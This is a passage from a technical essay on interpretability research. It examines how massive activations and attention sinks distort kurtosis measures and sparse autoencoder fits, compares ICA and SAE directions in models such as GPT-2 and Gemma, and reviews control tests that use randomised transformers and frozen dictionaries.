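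A sink has a large $a_{ts}$ for many later tokens, so it accumulates their gradients. In both small and large models, the gradient at the first token was typically 10 to 100 times the average for the next 31 tokens. RMSNorm scales the gradients it passes back in roughly inverse proportion to the length of its input vector, so a very long vector at the first token reduces this excess gradient.

Their best evidence is an experiment that changes only the gradients. They trained a 0.3-billion-parameter model with exactly the same forward computation as the baseline, but weakened the gradients to small value vectors, which sink tokens tend to have. Massive activations shrank, but sinks largely remained. This result is hard to explain if massive activations exist only because the forward computation needs them. The study covers only Llama-like models and doesn't rule out a role for the optimiser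 or the data.

The two accounts are compatible if sinks push the model to form spikes during training, and the trained model then uses the spikes to produce its sinks. The last row of the ablation table seems to conflict with this view, since weaker sinks went with much larger spikes. But the sink ratio was measured on 64-token texts, and that model was trained with no loss on the first 1,024 positions, so it may have sinks in longer texts that this ratio doesn't capture.

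Qiu and colleagues propose a related role for outlier dimensions. A large value in one coordinate lengthens the whole vector, so normalisation shrinks the other coordinates. The learned scale for the outlier coordinate can be tiny (0.006 in one case, where the average is about 1), so the coordinate itself adds little to the block's input. GPT-OSS, which has learned parameters that absorb spare attention, has no massive activations but still has outlier dimensions. This supports treating the two as separate phenomena, even if both work through normalisation.

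### Is the spike a sparse feature?

Statistically, a spike looks like an ideal sparse feature. It has its own direction, is absent from almost every token, and is strong when present. But its kurtosis depends mostly on the sequence length the researcher chooses. Suppose that only the first token of each sequence spikes, always at the same value, and that other values in that coordinate are negligible. In the same model, the excess kurtosis over tokens is then about 1,019 with sequences of 1,024 tokens and about 4,091 with sequences of 4,096 tokens.

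The spike also raises kurtosis in directions unrelated to it. In the LLaMA2-7B example, assume the ordinary entries have a root mean square of 0.5, a high estimate given their median size of 0.2. A random direction typically overlaps with the spike's direction by about 1/64. Along that random direction, the first token has a value of about 46 and ordinary tokens have values of about 0.5, so the excess kurtosis is roughly 800 for 1,024-token sequences. As in a scale mixture, high kurtosis along an SAE's decoder direction would not be evidence that the SAE had found anything.

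One can still reasonably argue that the spike is a feature. Being the first token is a property of the input, and the model represents it along a consistent direction and fails without the spike. In models like Mixtral-8x7B, the spike also appears on certain delimiters and function words, so its location depends on the text. A single latent could describe this behavior accurately.

Massive activations carry very little information about the particular text. Almost any token produces them in first position, and their size is nearly constant when they appear. The standard deviation of the largest value is about 5.5% of the mean in LLaMA2-7B and 1% in LLaMA2-13B. Fixing the massive values at their averages does not measurably harm the model.

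Shi, Wang and colleagues masked part of the first token's input to attention in a fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, starting with the coordinates that have the largest learned scales. Masking 10% of coordinates raised the average score on five benchmarks from 64.4 to 64.9, while masking all of them lowered it to 37.9. They conclude that sinks encode useful signals. But removing a constant that the model relies on would cause the same kind of drop, so the experiment doesn't show that the first token holds content specific to the text.

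We can therefore count the spike as one sparse feature without treating its kurtosis as evidence for the sparse-feature assumption. The assumption requires many sparse features, and this one alone can produce most of the measured kurtosis. Spikes are also clearly not independent across tokens. If they occurred independently at a rate of one per 1,024 tokens, about 37% of 1,024-token sequences would have none and 26% would have more than one. In a model like LLaMA2-13B, almost every sequence has exactly one spike, on the first token.

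### What extreme tokens do to a fitted dictionary

An SAE minimises squared error, so a token's influence on the loss grows with the square of its activation norm. If 1% of tokens have norm 10 and the rest have norm 1, the 1% contribute $0.01 \times 100 = 1$ to the average squared norm and the other 99% contribute 0.99, so the 1% make up about half of the total.

Massive activations can concentrate most of a sequence's squared norm in one token. In the LLaMA2-7B example, the first token has a squared norm of about 8.8 million, while an ordinary token's is 1,024. In a 1,024-token sequence, the first token therefore holds 89% of the total. An SAE that reconstructed this token perfectly and output zero for all the others would still account for 89% of the squared norm, so a good overall reconstruction score would be almost no evidence that the SAE reconstructs ordinary tokens well.

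The spike can also distort the SAE's offset $b_d$. The constant that minimises squared error is the mean, and the spike alone would raise the mean in coordinate 1415 to about 2.5. That is more than ten times the typical size of an entry on ordinary tokens, where the latents would have to cancel it. Once the SAE has a latent for the spike, the offset can return to a value that suits ordinary tokens. A single latent is nearly enough to represent both massive values, since each varies by about 5.5% of its size, as we'd expect if they stay in a fixed ratio.

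However, even a 1% error in the spike's reconstructed length adds about 880 to the squared error, nearly as much as failing to reconstruct an ordinary token at all. Training may therefore add latents for slight variations of a vector that functions as a constant in later blocks.

### Preprocessing

The simplest remedy is to leave out the extreme tokens. *Gemma Scope* (2024), a large collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, excludes the tokens that mark the beginning and end of a text and the padding that fills out short texts. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) also excludes beginning-of-text and padding tokens from its Gemma-2-2B data, but it still limits unusually large gradients and skips batches whose loss exceeds five times the running average. This suggests that removing special tokens doesn't guarantee smooth training.

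Excluding only special tokens can miss spikes. If a text starts without a beginning-of-text token, the first ordinary word will almost certainly spike instead, and some models also spike on full stops or line breaks. Selecting tokens by norm avoids this. *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens* (2026) does so in DINOv2, an image transformer whose tokens are patches of a picture. It trains a separate SAE on the 2.37% of patch tokens with the largest norms instead of discarding them.

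*Gemma Scope* divides all activations by a fixed scalar so that their mean squared norm is 1, which lets the same training settings work across layers whose norms differ by orders of magnitude. This doesn't change the ratio between tokens with large and small norms, and it can make ordinary tokens too small if the spikes are still in the data. In the LLaMA2-7B example, ordinary tokens would have a mean squared norm of 0.11 instead of 1. An L1 penalty chosen for unit norm would then be about three times too strong for them, relative to the squared error.

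Another remedy is whitening, which gives every direction variance 1. *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning* (2025) argues that whitening stops training from favouring high-variance directions and makes the reconstruction problem better conditioned. In our example, it cuts the spike's share of the total squared norm to about one part in 4,096. But the kurtosis along the spike's direction stays the same, because kurtosis doesn't depend on scale. Ordinary variation in that direction also nearly vanishes; a value of 0.2, for example, shrinks to 0.002. Whitening also leaves a token whose activation is large in every direction just as extreme relative to other tokens.

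Row normalisation gives every token's vector the same norm. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) normalises GPT-2 small's activations to a norm of $\sqrt{768}$ before training SAEs. *ScopeSAE* (2026) fits one SAE to activations from several layers. It subtracts each token's mean over coordinates, divides by the standard deviation, and divides each token's squared error by its squared norm. The first two steps already make the norms nearly equal, so dividing the error adds little.

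The clearest measurements of its effect come from ICA. *ICA Lens* (Liu and Han, 2026) ran FastICA, a standard ICA algorithm, on GPT-2 small with and without row normalisation. The algorithm improves its directions step by step until they stop changing. A layer passes the paper's strict rule if every direction has stopped changing, and the softer rule if at least 95% have. The table shows how many of the model's 12 layers passed.

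| Tokens used | Strict, raw | Strict, normalised | Softer, raw | Softer, normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2 | 9 | 2 | 9 |
| 3,000 | 3 | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| 10,000 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| 100,000 | 7 | 7 | 9 | 9 |
| 1,000,000 | 2 | 8 | 6 | 10 |

Normalisation helped at four of the five sample sizes and made no difference at 100,000 tokens. Without it, the count varies so much (from 7 layers down to 2 as the sample grows) that a few extreme tokens may well decide whether a fit converges. FastICA whitens its input first, so whitening alone didn't solve the problem. This is as expected, because ICA searches for non-Gaussian directions and rare, enormous values make a direction strongly non-Gaussian. The table counts only fits that converged and doesn't measure whether the directions are meaningful.

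Row normalisation discards each token's length. In pre-norm models this removes little information that the next block could use, since the block normalises its input anyway. The length still affects the residual stream, because adding the same block output changes the direction of a short vector much more than that of a long one. Putting a reconstruction back into the model also requires storing the original scale, as *ScopeSAE* does.

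Row normalisation can leave the spike's direction in the data. In the LLaMA2-7B example, it brings the kurtosis along random directions back to about the Gaussian value, but the excess kurtosis along the spike's direction is still around 650, because the first token has a value of 1 along that direction and ordinary tokens have values of about 1/64. A search for non-Gaussian directions could therefore return one that only marks the start of the text, unless the researcher also removes the first tokens.

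## Searching for non-Gaussian directions

Random projections reveal little about sparse features, so researchers have to search for informative directions. Independent component analysis (ICA) does this explicitly. According to ICA theory, whether the search can succeed depends on non-Gaussianity rather than sparsity.

### Why ICA can't recover Gaussian sources

ICA models each data vector as $x = Az + \mu$, where $\mu$ is a constant, the entries of $z$ (the "sources") are independent, and each column of $A$ is the direction of one source. The sparse-feature assumption uses the same kind of sum, but ICA requires the sources to be independent and doesn't require them to be sparse.

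No method can determine the sources' order, signs or sizes, because changing the columns of $A$ to match can cancel any change in them. For example, doubling a column and halving its source leaves $x$ unchanged. We can therefore give every source variance 1. If there are as many sources as dimensions, the whitened data are the sources after an unknown rotation, which ICA has to find.

If the sources are Gaussian, the data can't show which rotation is correct. The joint density of two independent standard Gaussian sources is proportional to $e^{-(z_1^2+z_2^2)/2}$, which depends only on the distance from the origin, so every rotation gives another pair of independent standard Gaussians. If each source is instead $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, the points lie on the corners of a square, and we can see how far the square has turned. Auddy and Yuan (2023) point out in *Large Dimensional Independent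 Component Analysis* that one source can be Gaussian, because the directions of the others determine its direction.

Kurtosis is one way to recognise the right rotation. If source $j$ has excess kurtosis $\gamma_j$, the earlier formula for a projection along a direction $w$ of length one simplifies to

$$\text{excess kurtosis of } w \cdot z = \sum_j w_j^4\, \gamma_j.$$

The squares $w_j^2$ add up to 1, so the fourth powers add up to less than 1 unless $w$ points along a single source. If two sources each have an excess kurtosis of 6, the projection has an excess kurtosis of 6 along either source and 3 halfway between them. Forré proves that the absolute value of the projection's excess kurtosis is largest exactly along the source or sources with the most extreme kurtosis, if at least one $\gamma_j$ is nonzero. Other measures of non-Gaussianity can work when every $\gamma_j$ is zero.

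### How the search works

ICA subtracts the mean, whitens the data, and then looks for the rotation that makes the projections least Gaussian. FastICA starts from a random direction $w$ and repeats the update

$$w \leftarrow \mathbb{E}\big[x\, G'(w \cdot x)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[G''(w \cdot x)\big]\, w,$$

rescaling $w$ to length one each time. $G$ is a function chosen to measure non-Gaussianity. With $G(s) = s^4/4$ and independent sources, the update replaces each weight $w_j$ with $\gamma_j w_j^3$. If two sources have equal kurtosis and weights of 0.8 and 0.6, one step gives 0.92 and 0.39, and the next gives 0.997 and 0.07. The direction moves quickly to whichever source it already favoured. In practice, as Ricci, Bardone and Goldt (2025), in *Feature learning from non-Gaussian inputs*, explain, people prefer a slower-growing function such as $\log\cosh$, which is less sensitive to outliers.

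FastICA returns at most as many components as there are dimensions, because a rotation has only that many axes. This is a serious limit if features are in superposition. Suppose we pick 2,048 of the 16,384 random feature directions in the earlier example. Any two are nearly perpendicular, but the closest fully perpendicular set has an average cosine similarity of only about 0.85 with them. Even if ICA found that set, each component would pick up several other features, and most features would have no component.

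The limit comes from the algorithm rather than from the theory of identifiability. A theorem of Kagan, Linnik and Rao, which Forré proves, states that if the sources are independent, none is Gaussian and no two share a direction, then only one set of directions fits the data. This holds even with more sources than dimensions. So in principle, independence and non-Gaussianity could determine the directions of superposed features without any assumption of sparsity.

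But independence is a strong assumption. The textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (Buchanan, Pai and colleagues, 2026) groups ICA with dictionary learning as classical models that assume linear and independent structure. FastICA returns directions whether or not the features meet that assumption.

### Interpretability scores and kurtosis

In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) looked for a link between heavy tails and interpretability. They trained SAEs mainly on Pythia-70M, a small open model, and scored the latents' interpretability automatically. GPT-4 wrote a description of each latent from five text fragments that strongly activated it. GPT-3.5 then used the description to predict the latent's activity on five more such fragments and five random ones. The score is the correlation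 between predicted and actual activity.

This score correlates only weakly with the skew and kurtosis of a latent's distribution. The paper's text gives correlations of 0.19 for skew and 0.24 for kurtosis, but the table it refers to gives 0.20 and 0.15. Depending on which figure is correct, kurtosis accounts for between 2% and 6% of the variance in scores. The correlations might be stronger over a wider range of directions, since SAE training already favours latents that are usually off.

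They also compared SAE latents with directions from other methods, using 150 of each. ICA did best of the alternatives, ahead of random directions, coordinate axes and principal component analysis (PCA), which picks the directions of largest variance. It was comparable to the SAE in layer 4 and nearly as good in the final layer. They trained ICA on about 4 million activations and the SAEs on 5 to 50 million, so the comparison may be slightly unfair to ICA.

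In *autointerpretation finds sparse coding beats alternatives*, an earlier post from the same project, ICA did less well on an MLP block, where its directions scored no better than single neurons. The post also notes that some residual-stream directions stay high throughout passages full of numbers. A description such as "numeric values" then scores well by separating those passages from random text, even if it explains nothing about variation within them. A good score also doesn't establish that training produced the features, since *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* found similar scores for SAEs fitted to untrained networks.

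### Random, SAE and ICA directions compared

*ICA Lens*, by Liu and Han, measures the kurtosis directly. They studied GPT-2 small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B Base, sampling one million activations per layer from varied text and truncating documents at 1,024 tokens. They row-normalised the activations. For Gemma, the released fit, *ICA Lens for google/gemma-2-2b*, also leaves out the start-of-text token. If FastICA didn't converge in a layer, they halved the number of components until it did, so some layers have fewer components than dimensions.

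They then computed the excess kurtosis of each layer's activations along three kinds of direction: 32,768 random directions, the decoder directions of a public SAE, and the ICA directions. In all three models, excess kurtosis was close to zero along the random directions, clearly higher along the SAE directions, and higher still along the ICA directions. This pattern held across layers. Their plots show medians and the middle half of each distribution.

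This is better evidence for sparse features than a heavy-tailed pooled histogram. Each kurtosis value describes one direction over many tokens, so differences between coordinates can't inflate it. Row normalisation also removes differences in vector length between tokens, and the kurtosis along random directions shows that little of that scale mixture remains. The learned directions therefore differ from random ones in a way that the earlier example of rescaled Gaussian vectors can't reproduce.

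A subtler scale mixture could remain even among tokens with equal total length, because they can differ in how much of that length lies in a particular subspace. For example, tokens in computer code might vary a lot within one subspace while other tokens hardly vary there at all. Every direction in that subspace would then have heavy tails, without any single direction being special. Random directions drawn from the subspace would reveal this, but random directions drawn from the whole space wouldn't.

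The difference in kurtosis between ICA and SAE directions is harder to interpret than the difference between either and random directions. Liu and Han projected activations onto the directions that ICA uses to read off its components, but for SAEs they used the decoder directions, which reconstruct the activation. A reading direction can be tilted away from other features to reduce interference, which raises its kurtosis. Neel Nanda (2023), in *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic's Dictionary Learning Paper*, found a median cosine similarity of only 0.5 between the encoder and decoder directions of an SAE's latents. The SAE's kurtosis might be closer to ICA's if measured along its encoder directions.

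FastICA can find sources with negative as well as positive excess kurtosis. The source in Ricci and colleagues' main synthetic test, which is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, has the lowest possible value, −2. Yet of the 150 ICA components that Liu and Han sampled at random and list individually, 149 had positive excess kurtosis. The medians for the three models were between 17 and 24. This is what we would expect if most of the distinctive directions are rarely active. It doesn't rule out features that are on half the time, because their excess kurtosis can't go below −2 and interference could easily hide it.

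### What the ICA components respond to

Liu and Han examined those 150 components by hand. Annotators could suggest a label for 142 and had high confidence in 127. A second annotator then wrote new sentences that should or shouldn't activate each of the 127, and judged 121 labels supported and six partly supported. One GPT-2 component labelled "After" scored −22.4 on "after" in "I went outside to play after I finished my homework". Replacing "after" with "when" changed the score to −1.0. The sign of a component is arbitrary. The audit covered only ICA components, so we don't know how many random directions would have received labels under the same procedure.

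They also measured how much context each component needs. For a token where a component is strongly active, they reran the model on that token alone, then on that token and the one before it, and so on up to eleven tokens. They recorded the shortest input for which the component kept its sign and ranked among the 15 strongest. The average over roughly 20 such tokens is the component's effective receptive field.

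Components with higher kurtosis tended to need less context, with rank correlations between −0.41 and −0.50 in the three models. A component for "After" needs only that token and has an excess kurtosis of 298, while a Gemma component for referring back to one of two alternatives needs 8.6 tokens on average and has an excess kurtosis of 9.8. Exceptions include a Qwen component for a memorised string in code, which has a kurtosis of 184 but a receptive field beyond the eleven-token limit. Early layers contain mostly local components, and later layers contain more that depend on context.

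The weak correlation that Cunningham and colleagues found may depend partly on which features are easy to describe, and less on which directions the model uses. A person or a language model can easily describe a component whose strongest examples all contain the same word, and such components tend to have high kurtosis.

### Usefulness and overlap with SAEs

To see whether the directions are useful, Liu and Han ran two tests from SAEBench, a set of benchmarks for SAEs. One of them, sparse probing, selects the few components that best separate a class of texts, such as world news, from other texts, and trains a linear classifier on only those components. On average over eight datasets and two layers per model, ICA was competitive with public SAEs that have far more latents. It consistently beat PCA and ITDA, a method that builds its dictionary with little training.

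The comparison with PCA matters most here. When neither method drops dimensions, ICA and PCA describe the same space with the same number of components, but ICA also rotates the components towards non-Gaussian directions. If that rotation were arbitrary, we wouldn't expect it to concentrate information about a text's topic in fewer components.

The other test removes the components most associated with a class and checks whether this affects that class's classifier more than the others. ICA did better than SAEs when the test removed a small or medium number of components, but SAEs matched or overtook it when the test removed more. Liu and Han caution that this benchmark is sensitive to its settings. Both tests assess whether components are useful for classification, so neither measures how many features are active on a token.

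ICA and SAEs find partly similar directions. For each ICA component, Liu and Han found the SAE decoder direction with the highest absolute cosine similarity. Most matches were moderate, but some were much weaker or stronger. In GPT-2 small, the similarities for the examples they list range from 0.10 to 0.75, with the "After" component at 0.44.

Among 30,000 random directions in 768 dimensions, the closest match to a given direction typically has a cosine similarity of about 0.15. A similarity of 0.44 is therefore far above chance, though the two directions are still 64 degrees apart. The SAE latent nearest to the "After" component was also the most active latent on that component's strongest example, while the latent matched at 0.10 was inactive on its component's strongest example.

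Two methods with different objectives found related directions, which makes it less likely that either set is purely a product of how its method was trained. The methods aren't fully independent, though, because both favour projections that are usually small and occasionally large.

### Rare words and clusters

High kurtosis along a direction can come from very simple properties of text. Suppose a component takes one value on a single word and another value everywhere else. If the word makes up a share $q$ of tokens, the excess kurtosis is

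$$\frac{1}{q(1-q)} - 6.$$

A variable that is 1 on a given word and 0 elsewhere has an excess kurtosis of about 95 if the word makes up 1% of tokens, and about 995 if it makes up 0.1%. Most words are rare, and the residual stream starts out as an encoding of the current token. A network could therefore have many high-kurtosis directions just from representing token identity.

Liu and Han's list of sampled components suggests that words contribute a lot. The table gives the median excess kurtosis for components the annotators classed as responding to words, and for those they classed as responding to sentence-level patterns or the broader topic or genre.

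| Model | Word components | Sentence and topic components |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 33 | 14 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 25 | 7 |
| Qwen 3.5 2B Base | 73 | 19 |

These groups are small, with 8 to 23 components each, and the word components come more often from early layers. ICA also found strongly non-Gaussian directions in the token embeddings, before any block had processed the text. One Qwen component for "where" had an excess kurtosis of 107 across the vocabulary.

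Word identity can't explain all of the heavy tails, since the sentence and topic components have them too. A GPT-2 component for video-game language, with a kurtosis of 31, scored 16.4 on the word "by" in a sentence about a fight in a game, but −0.3 on the same word in a matched sentence about an office project. A direct test would be to subtract the token's average from each activation and measure the kurtosis again, since any heavy tails that remained would have to come from context.

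Clusters of text could also produce positive excess kurtosis. The formula above applies to a direction that separates one tight, distant cluster from the rest. If one kind of document formed such a cluster and made up 5% of tokens, the excess kurtosis would be about 15, close to the median for the sampled components. It is positive for any such cluster with less than about 21% of tokens.

Membership of a particular cluster and the identity of a particular word seem to count as sparse features if sparsity is the only requirement. But each token has only one identity, and a text usually belongs to one genre, so these features exclude each other instead of combining freely. High kurtosis along individual directions can't distinguish freely combining features from a lookup table with one entry per token.

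### What the search itself contributes

Directions chosen for their non-Gaussianity will always look somewhat non-Gaussian in the data used to choose them. Suppose the activations at $n$ tokens are pure Gaussian noise in $d$ dimensions, and we choose the direction that points at one of them. That activation has length about $\sqrt{d}$, so its projection alone adds about $d^2$ to the sum of fourth powers and raises the excess kurtosis to about $d^2/n$. With a million tokens, this is 0.6 at GPT-2 small's width of 768 and 5.3 at Gemma 2 2B's width of 2,304.

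Auddy and Yuan prove that searching for the direction with the highest sample kurtosis can fail even when the data have independent non-Gaussian sources. If the number of samples $n$ is below some constant times $d^2$, where $d$ is the model's width, that direction is, with high probability, nearly perpendicular to every true source. $d^2$ is about 590,000 for GPT-2 small and 5.3 million for Gemma. The theorem doesn't give a usable value for the constant, but a million samples looks much safer for GPT-2 small than for Gemma.

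FastICA can need even more data. In Ricci and colleagues' synthetic test, where one direction is non-Gaussian and the rest are Gaussian, it needed on the order of $d^4$ samples to find that direction reliably. On photographs, about $d^2$ samples were enough, which they attribute to how strongly non-Gaussian photographs are. Activations may be similar, so we can't infer the sample size they require from the synthetic result.

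Selection probably doesn't explain most of the ICA components. Their typical values are well above 5.3, and most of the audited components responded correctly to newly written sentences, which a component that pointed only at one unusual token wouldn't do. The $\log\cosh$ function also gives a single outlier much less influence than kurtosis does. Selection could still inflate the medians, and it could account for some components at the low end, since six of the 47 residual-stream components sampled from Gemma had values below 5.3. Fitting ICA on one set of documents and measuring kurtosis on another would show how much of the gap remains.

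### Kurtosis over neurons

Nanda's replication also reports high kurtosis for SAE features, but for a different quantity. He trained an SAE with 16,384 latents on the 2,048 neurons of a one-layer model. For each latent, he took the kurtosis of the 2,048 numbers in its decoder direction. Excluding a large group of latents that almost never fired, nearly all had higher kurtosis than a Gaussian baseline, with a few as high as 1,700.

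This shows that the SAE's directions are not random relative to the neurons. We would expect that, because the activation function acts on each neuron separately and so makes the neuron axes special. Still, by Nanda's measure, about 92% of the latents were spread over many neurons, and only about 4% were mostly a single neuron. A direction can be spread out by this measure and still have high kurtosis. For example, if ten neurons equally share 34% of a decoder direction's squared length and the rest is Gaussian, the direction counts as spread out but has an excess kurtosis of about 22.

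Kurtosis over neurons doesn't measure how often a latent is active. A latent that is active on every token could write to a single neuron, giving an excess kurtosis above 2,000, while the decoder direction of one that is active once in a million tokens could be Gaussian. *Understanding SAE Features with the Logit Lens* instead takes the kurtosis of a latent's effects on the scores of all the words in the vocabulary, which doesn't measure how often the latent is active either.

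## Testing sparse fits against controls

ICA finds at most one direction per dimension, and kurtosis describes one direction at a time. To test the sparse-feature assumption on whole activations, we can fit a sparse dictionary to them and measure how much it reconstructs. The result is hard to interpret because a sparse dictionary reconstructs part of almost any data.

Suppose a dictionary consists of 73,728 random directions in 2,304 dimensions, the same size as one SAE for Gemma 2 2B. For any vector, the 160 directions that overlap with it most have squared cosine similarities that add up to about $S = 0.7$. A weighted sum of these directions can reproduce roughly $S/(1+S)$ of the vector's squared length, or a little over 40%. This fraction is the same for every vector because the directions are random. The dictionary therefore reconstructs sums of sparse features and Gaussian noise equally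 well, so a reconstruction score means little without a control.

### A measure of sparsity and its range

Deng, Tao and Benton (2023), in *Measuring Feature Sparsity in Language Models*, looked for a number that would estimate how many features are active. They fitted dictionaries with an L1 penalty, using a greedy search for the coefficients instead of an SAE's encoder, and computed

$$\text{normalised loss} = \frac{\text{mean of }\big(\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i a_i\big)}{\lambda \times \text{mean of } \max_i a_i}.$$

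If the reconstruction is perfect, this value is the sum of the coefficients divided by the largest one. Five features with strength 1 give 5, while three features with strengths of 1, 0.5 and 0.5 give 2. Reconstruction errors raise the value. Counting the nonzero coefficients worked less well because it overestimated the true number.

In a calibration on artificial data with 1,024 random feature directions in 256 dimensions, the measure tracked the true sparsity up to a value of about 20 and then levelled off. Feature strengths were uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, with an average of one half, so a value of 20 corresponds to about 40 active features.

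The measure also separated three sparse datasets from three controls: Gaussian data, data with random signs in every coordinate, and data with Gaussian directions and extremely variable lengths. The last control is a scale mixture, which raw kurtosis fails to distinguish from sparse data.

Deng and colleagues then applied it to the token embeddings of small BERT models, GPT-2, GPT-Neo and the TinyStories models (small models trained on simple stories). All scored far below a Gaussian of the same dimension. The estimated number of active features grew more slowly than the embedding width. Some directions were easy to interpret. In GPT-2, for example, the three largest components of "season" corresponded to television series, seasons of the year and lengths of time.

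The comparison has a weakness because the reference Gaussian had equal variance in every direction. Real embeddings vary more in some directions than in others, and this alone makes them easier to reconstruct. For example, a Gaussian confined to ten directions can have a normalised loss of about 4 without any sparse features. A Gaussian with the same covariance as the embeddings would have been a fairer control.

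In four BERT models, every layer scored as sparse. The embeddings were the sparsest, the middle layers were less sparse, and the last layers became sparser again. This may be because the middle layers hold many intermediate features, while the last layers keep only those needed for the prediction.

These results support sparsity when few features are active at once, but SAEs usually represent activations with more. The SAEs in the rest of this section mostly have an L0 between 32 and 320. L0 isn't on the same scale as the normalised loss, because it counts weak latents as much as strong ones, but much of that range probably lies where the normalised loss has levelled off. Deng and colleagues also warn that their measure may deteriorate when features greatly outnumber dimensions, because the data then look roughly Gaussian. They tested four and eight features per dimension, whereas SAEs often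 have 32 or more latents per dimension. A high normalised loss in a large model could therefore mean either that a hundred sparse features are active at once or that there are no sparse features.

### SAEs on untrained transformers

Another control keeps the text and the fitting procedure but removes what the transformer has learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Thomas Heap and colleagues trained TopK SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Each SAE kept 32 latents per token and had 64 latents per dimension. They compared five versions of each model:

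| Version | Weights | Token embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | Trained | Trained |
| Re-randomised, embeddings kept | Random, with the trained weights' mean and variance | Trained |
| Fully re-randomised | Random, with the trained weights' mean and variance | Random |
| Step 0 | Original starting values | Original starting values |
| Control | Trained | New Gaussian noise each time a token occurs |

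The scoring resembled that of Cunningham and colleagues, except that the language model used its description of a latent to judge whether marked tokens in a text activated that latent.

In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the control was close to chance. Trained and randomised versions differed more in the smallest models. Reconstruction quality was broadly similar for trained and randomised transformers, and often much worse for the control. Heap and colleagues also trained SAEs on ten times as much text for two of the models and got similar results.

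The randomised models give the word "tasks" the same embedding every time, but the control doesn't. The high scores therefore seem to depend on consistent token identities, which come from the text and not from training.

A short calculation shows how sparse structure can survive random weights. If an activation is $x = \sum_i a_i f_i$, multiplying it by any matrix $W$ gives

$$Wx = \sum_i a_i\,(W f_i).$$

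The strengths $a_i$ stay the same and only the directions change, so a sparse sum remains sparse. Transformers also contain nonlinear steps, so Heap and colleagues passed artificial sparse data and Gaussian data through a random two-layer network. Before the data passed through the network, SAEs needed much less activity to reconstruct the sparse data than to reconstruct the Gaussian data equally well. Afterwards the difference was much smaller, which suggests that random networks can also make their outputs look sparse whatever the input. Heap and colleagues leave open whether preserving sparsity or creating its appearance matters more in the random transformers.

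None of this is evidence against sparsity in trained activations. A random transformer's activations might also be sparse sums of features, most of which are words. But if so, a successful SAE fit doesn't show that training produced the features the SAE found.

### What separates trained from random

Heap and colleagues did find a measure that distinguishes trained models from randomised ones. For each latent, they took the texts that activated it most and computed the entropy of its activity over different tokens. Entropy is zero if the latent responds to a single token and rises as its activity spreads over more of them. It increased from layer to layer in trained models and stayed lower in randomised ones. High entropy alone isn't a sign of learning, since the noise control had it too. But only the trained models had latents that responded to many different tokens and still had accurate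 descriptions. One latent in layer 8 of the trained 6.9-billion-parameter model responded to words about economic development, whereas the example latents from randomised models mostly responded to single tokens such as "papers", "small" and "tasks".

Commenters in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE = dead salmon news?* attributed the overlapping scores to single-token latents, which are the easiest to describe. They also noted that Bricken and colleagues had already tried random weights in 2023, on a one-layer model. Many of the resulting latents responded to single tokens such as "span" or "file", and the researchers found the rest hard to interpret.

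Repeating the fit from different random starting points can also help. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) did this with SAEs on a trained GPT-2 and a randomly initialised one. SAEs on the random model could get high description scores, but their features didn't recur across runs. This is some evidence against the idea that random weights simply pass on the sparse structure of text, because features with fixed directions should recur. Either the single-token latents are less consistent than they look, or much of the apparent sparsity comes from the random network itself. Many features don't recur in trained models either. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) cites a finding by Paulo and Belrose that only about 30% of features are shared between runs.

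The difference is clearest when researchers know what a model should represent. Karvonen and colleagues trained SAEs on transformers that predict chess moves. The survey by Shi and colleagues reports two of their measures: how well single latents detect properties of the board, and how well the latents reconstruct the whole board.

| Method | Board properties | Board reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
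| Best SAEs, trained transformer | 0.48 | 0.85 |
| SAEs, random transformer | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Linear probes, trained transformer | 0.98 | 0.98 |

The SAEs therefore found information that the transformer had learned, but recovered less of it than probes trained for each property did. Heap and colleagues suggest that chess differs from language because a useful chess concept, such as a knight fork, need not be rare. In text, a meaningful word such as "serendipitous" is rare, so sparse structure and meaning coincide before any learning.

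### Recovering known features

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained transformer and tested the dictionary instead. They began with artificial activations that satisfy the sparse-feature assumption, built from 3,200 random feature directions in 100 dimensions, with 20 features active on average. They gave the SAEs the correct number of latents and the correct L0, and counted a feature as recovered if its cosine similarity with some latent's decoder direction exceeded 0.8.

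When all features were equally frequent, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them. Three other types recovered almost none but still explained about 67% of the variance. One of these, BatchTopK, which limits active latents across a whole batch instead of for each token, found 3 of the 3,200 features. When frequencies varied widely, as they seem to in real text, all four types explained 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others 7% to 9%, nearly all of them among the most frequent.

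Reconstructing 67% is not good in this setting, though Korznikov and colleagues treat it as good when they conclude that good reconstruction doesn't guarantee recovery. By the calculation at the start of this section, the best 20 of 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions can reproduce between 60% and 70% of any vector's squared length. The three failing SAEs therefore did about as well as a dictionary that had learned nothing. Comparing them with a random dictionary would have shown this without knowledge of the true features.

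The artificial data are also more crowded than typical SAE settings imply for real activations. The compressed-sensing threshold of $k\ln(N/k)$ is about 101 dimensions here, slightly more than the 100 available. For 73,728 features in 2,304 dimensions, with 160 active, the threshold is about 980 dimensions, or 43% of those available. But crowding can't be the whole explanation, because TopK succeeded on the same data when frequencies were equal. The four types also differed on a separate benchmark with correlated features, where TopK again matched the true directions best.

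### Frozen dictionaries on real activations

On real activations, where nobody knows the true features, Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with three restricted versions:

- Frozen decoder: the decoder directions are random and fixed, and the encoder learns when to use them.
- Frozen encoder: the encoder directions are random and fixed, and the decoder and the activation thresholds learn.
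- Soft-frozen decoder: each decoder direction can move, but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.

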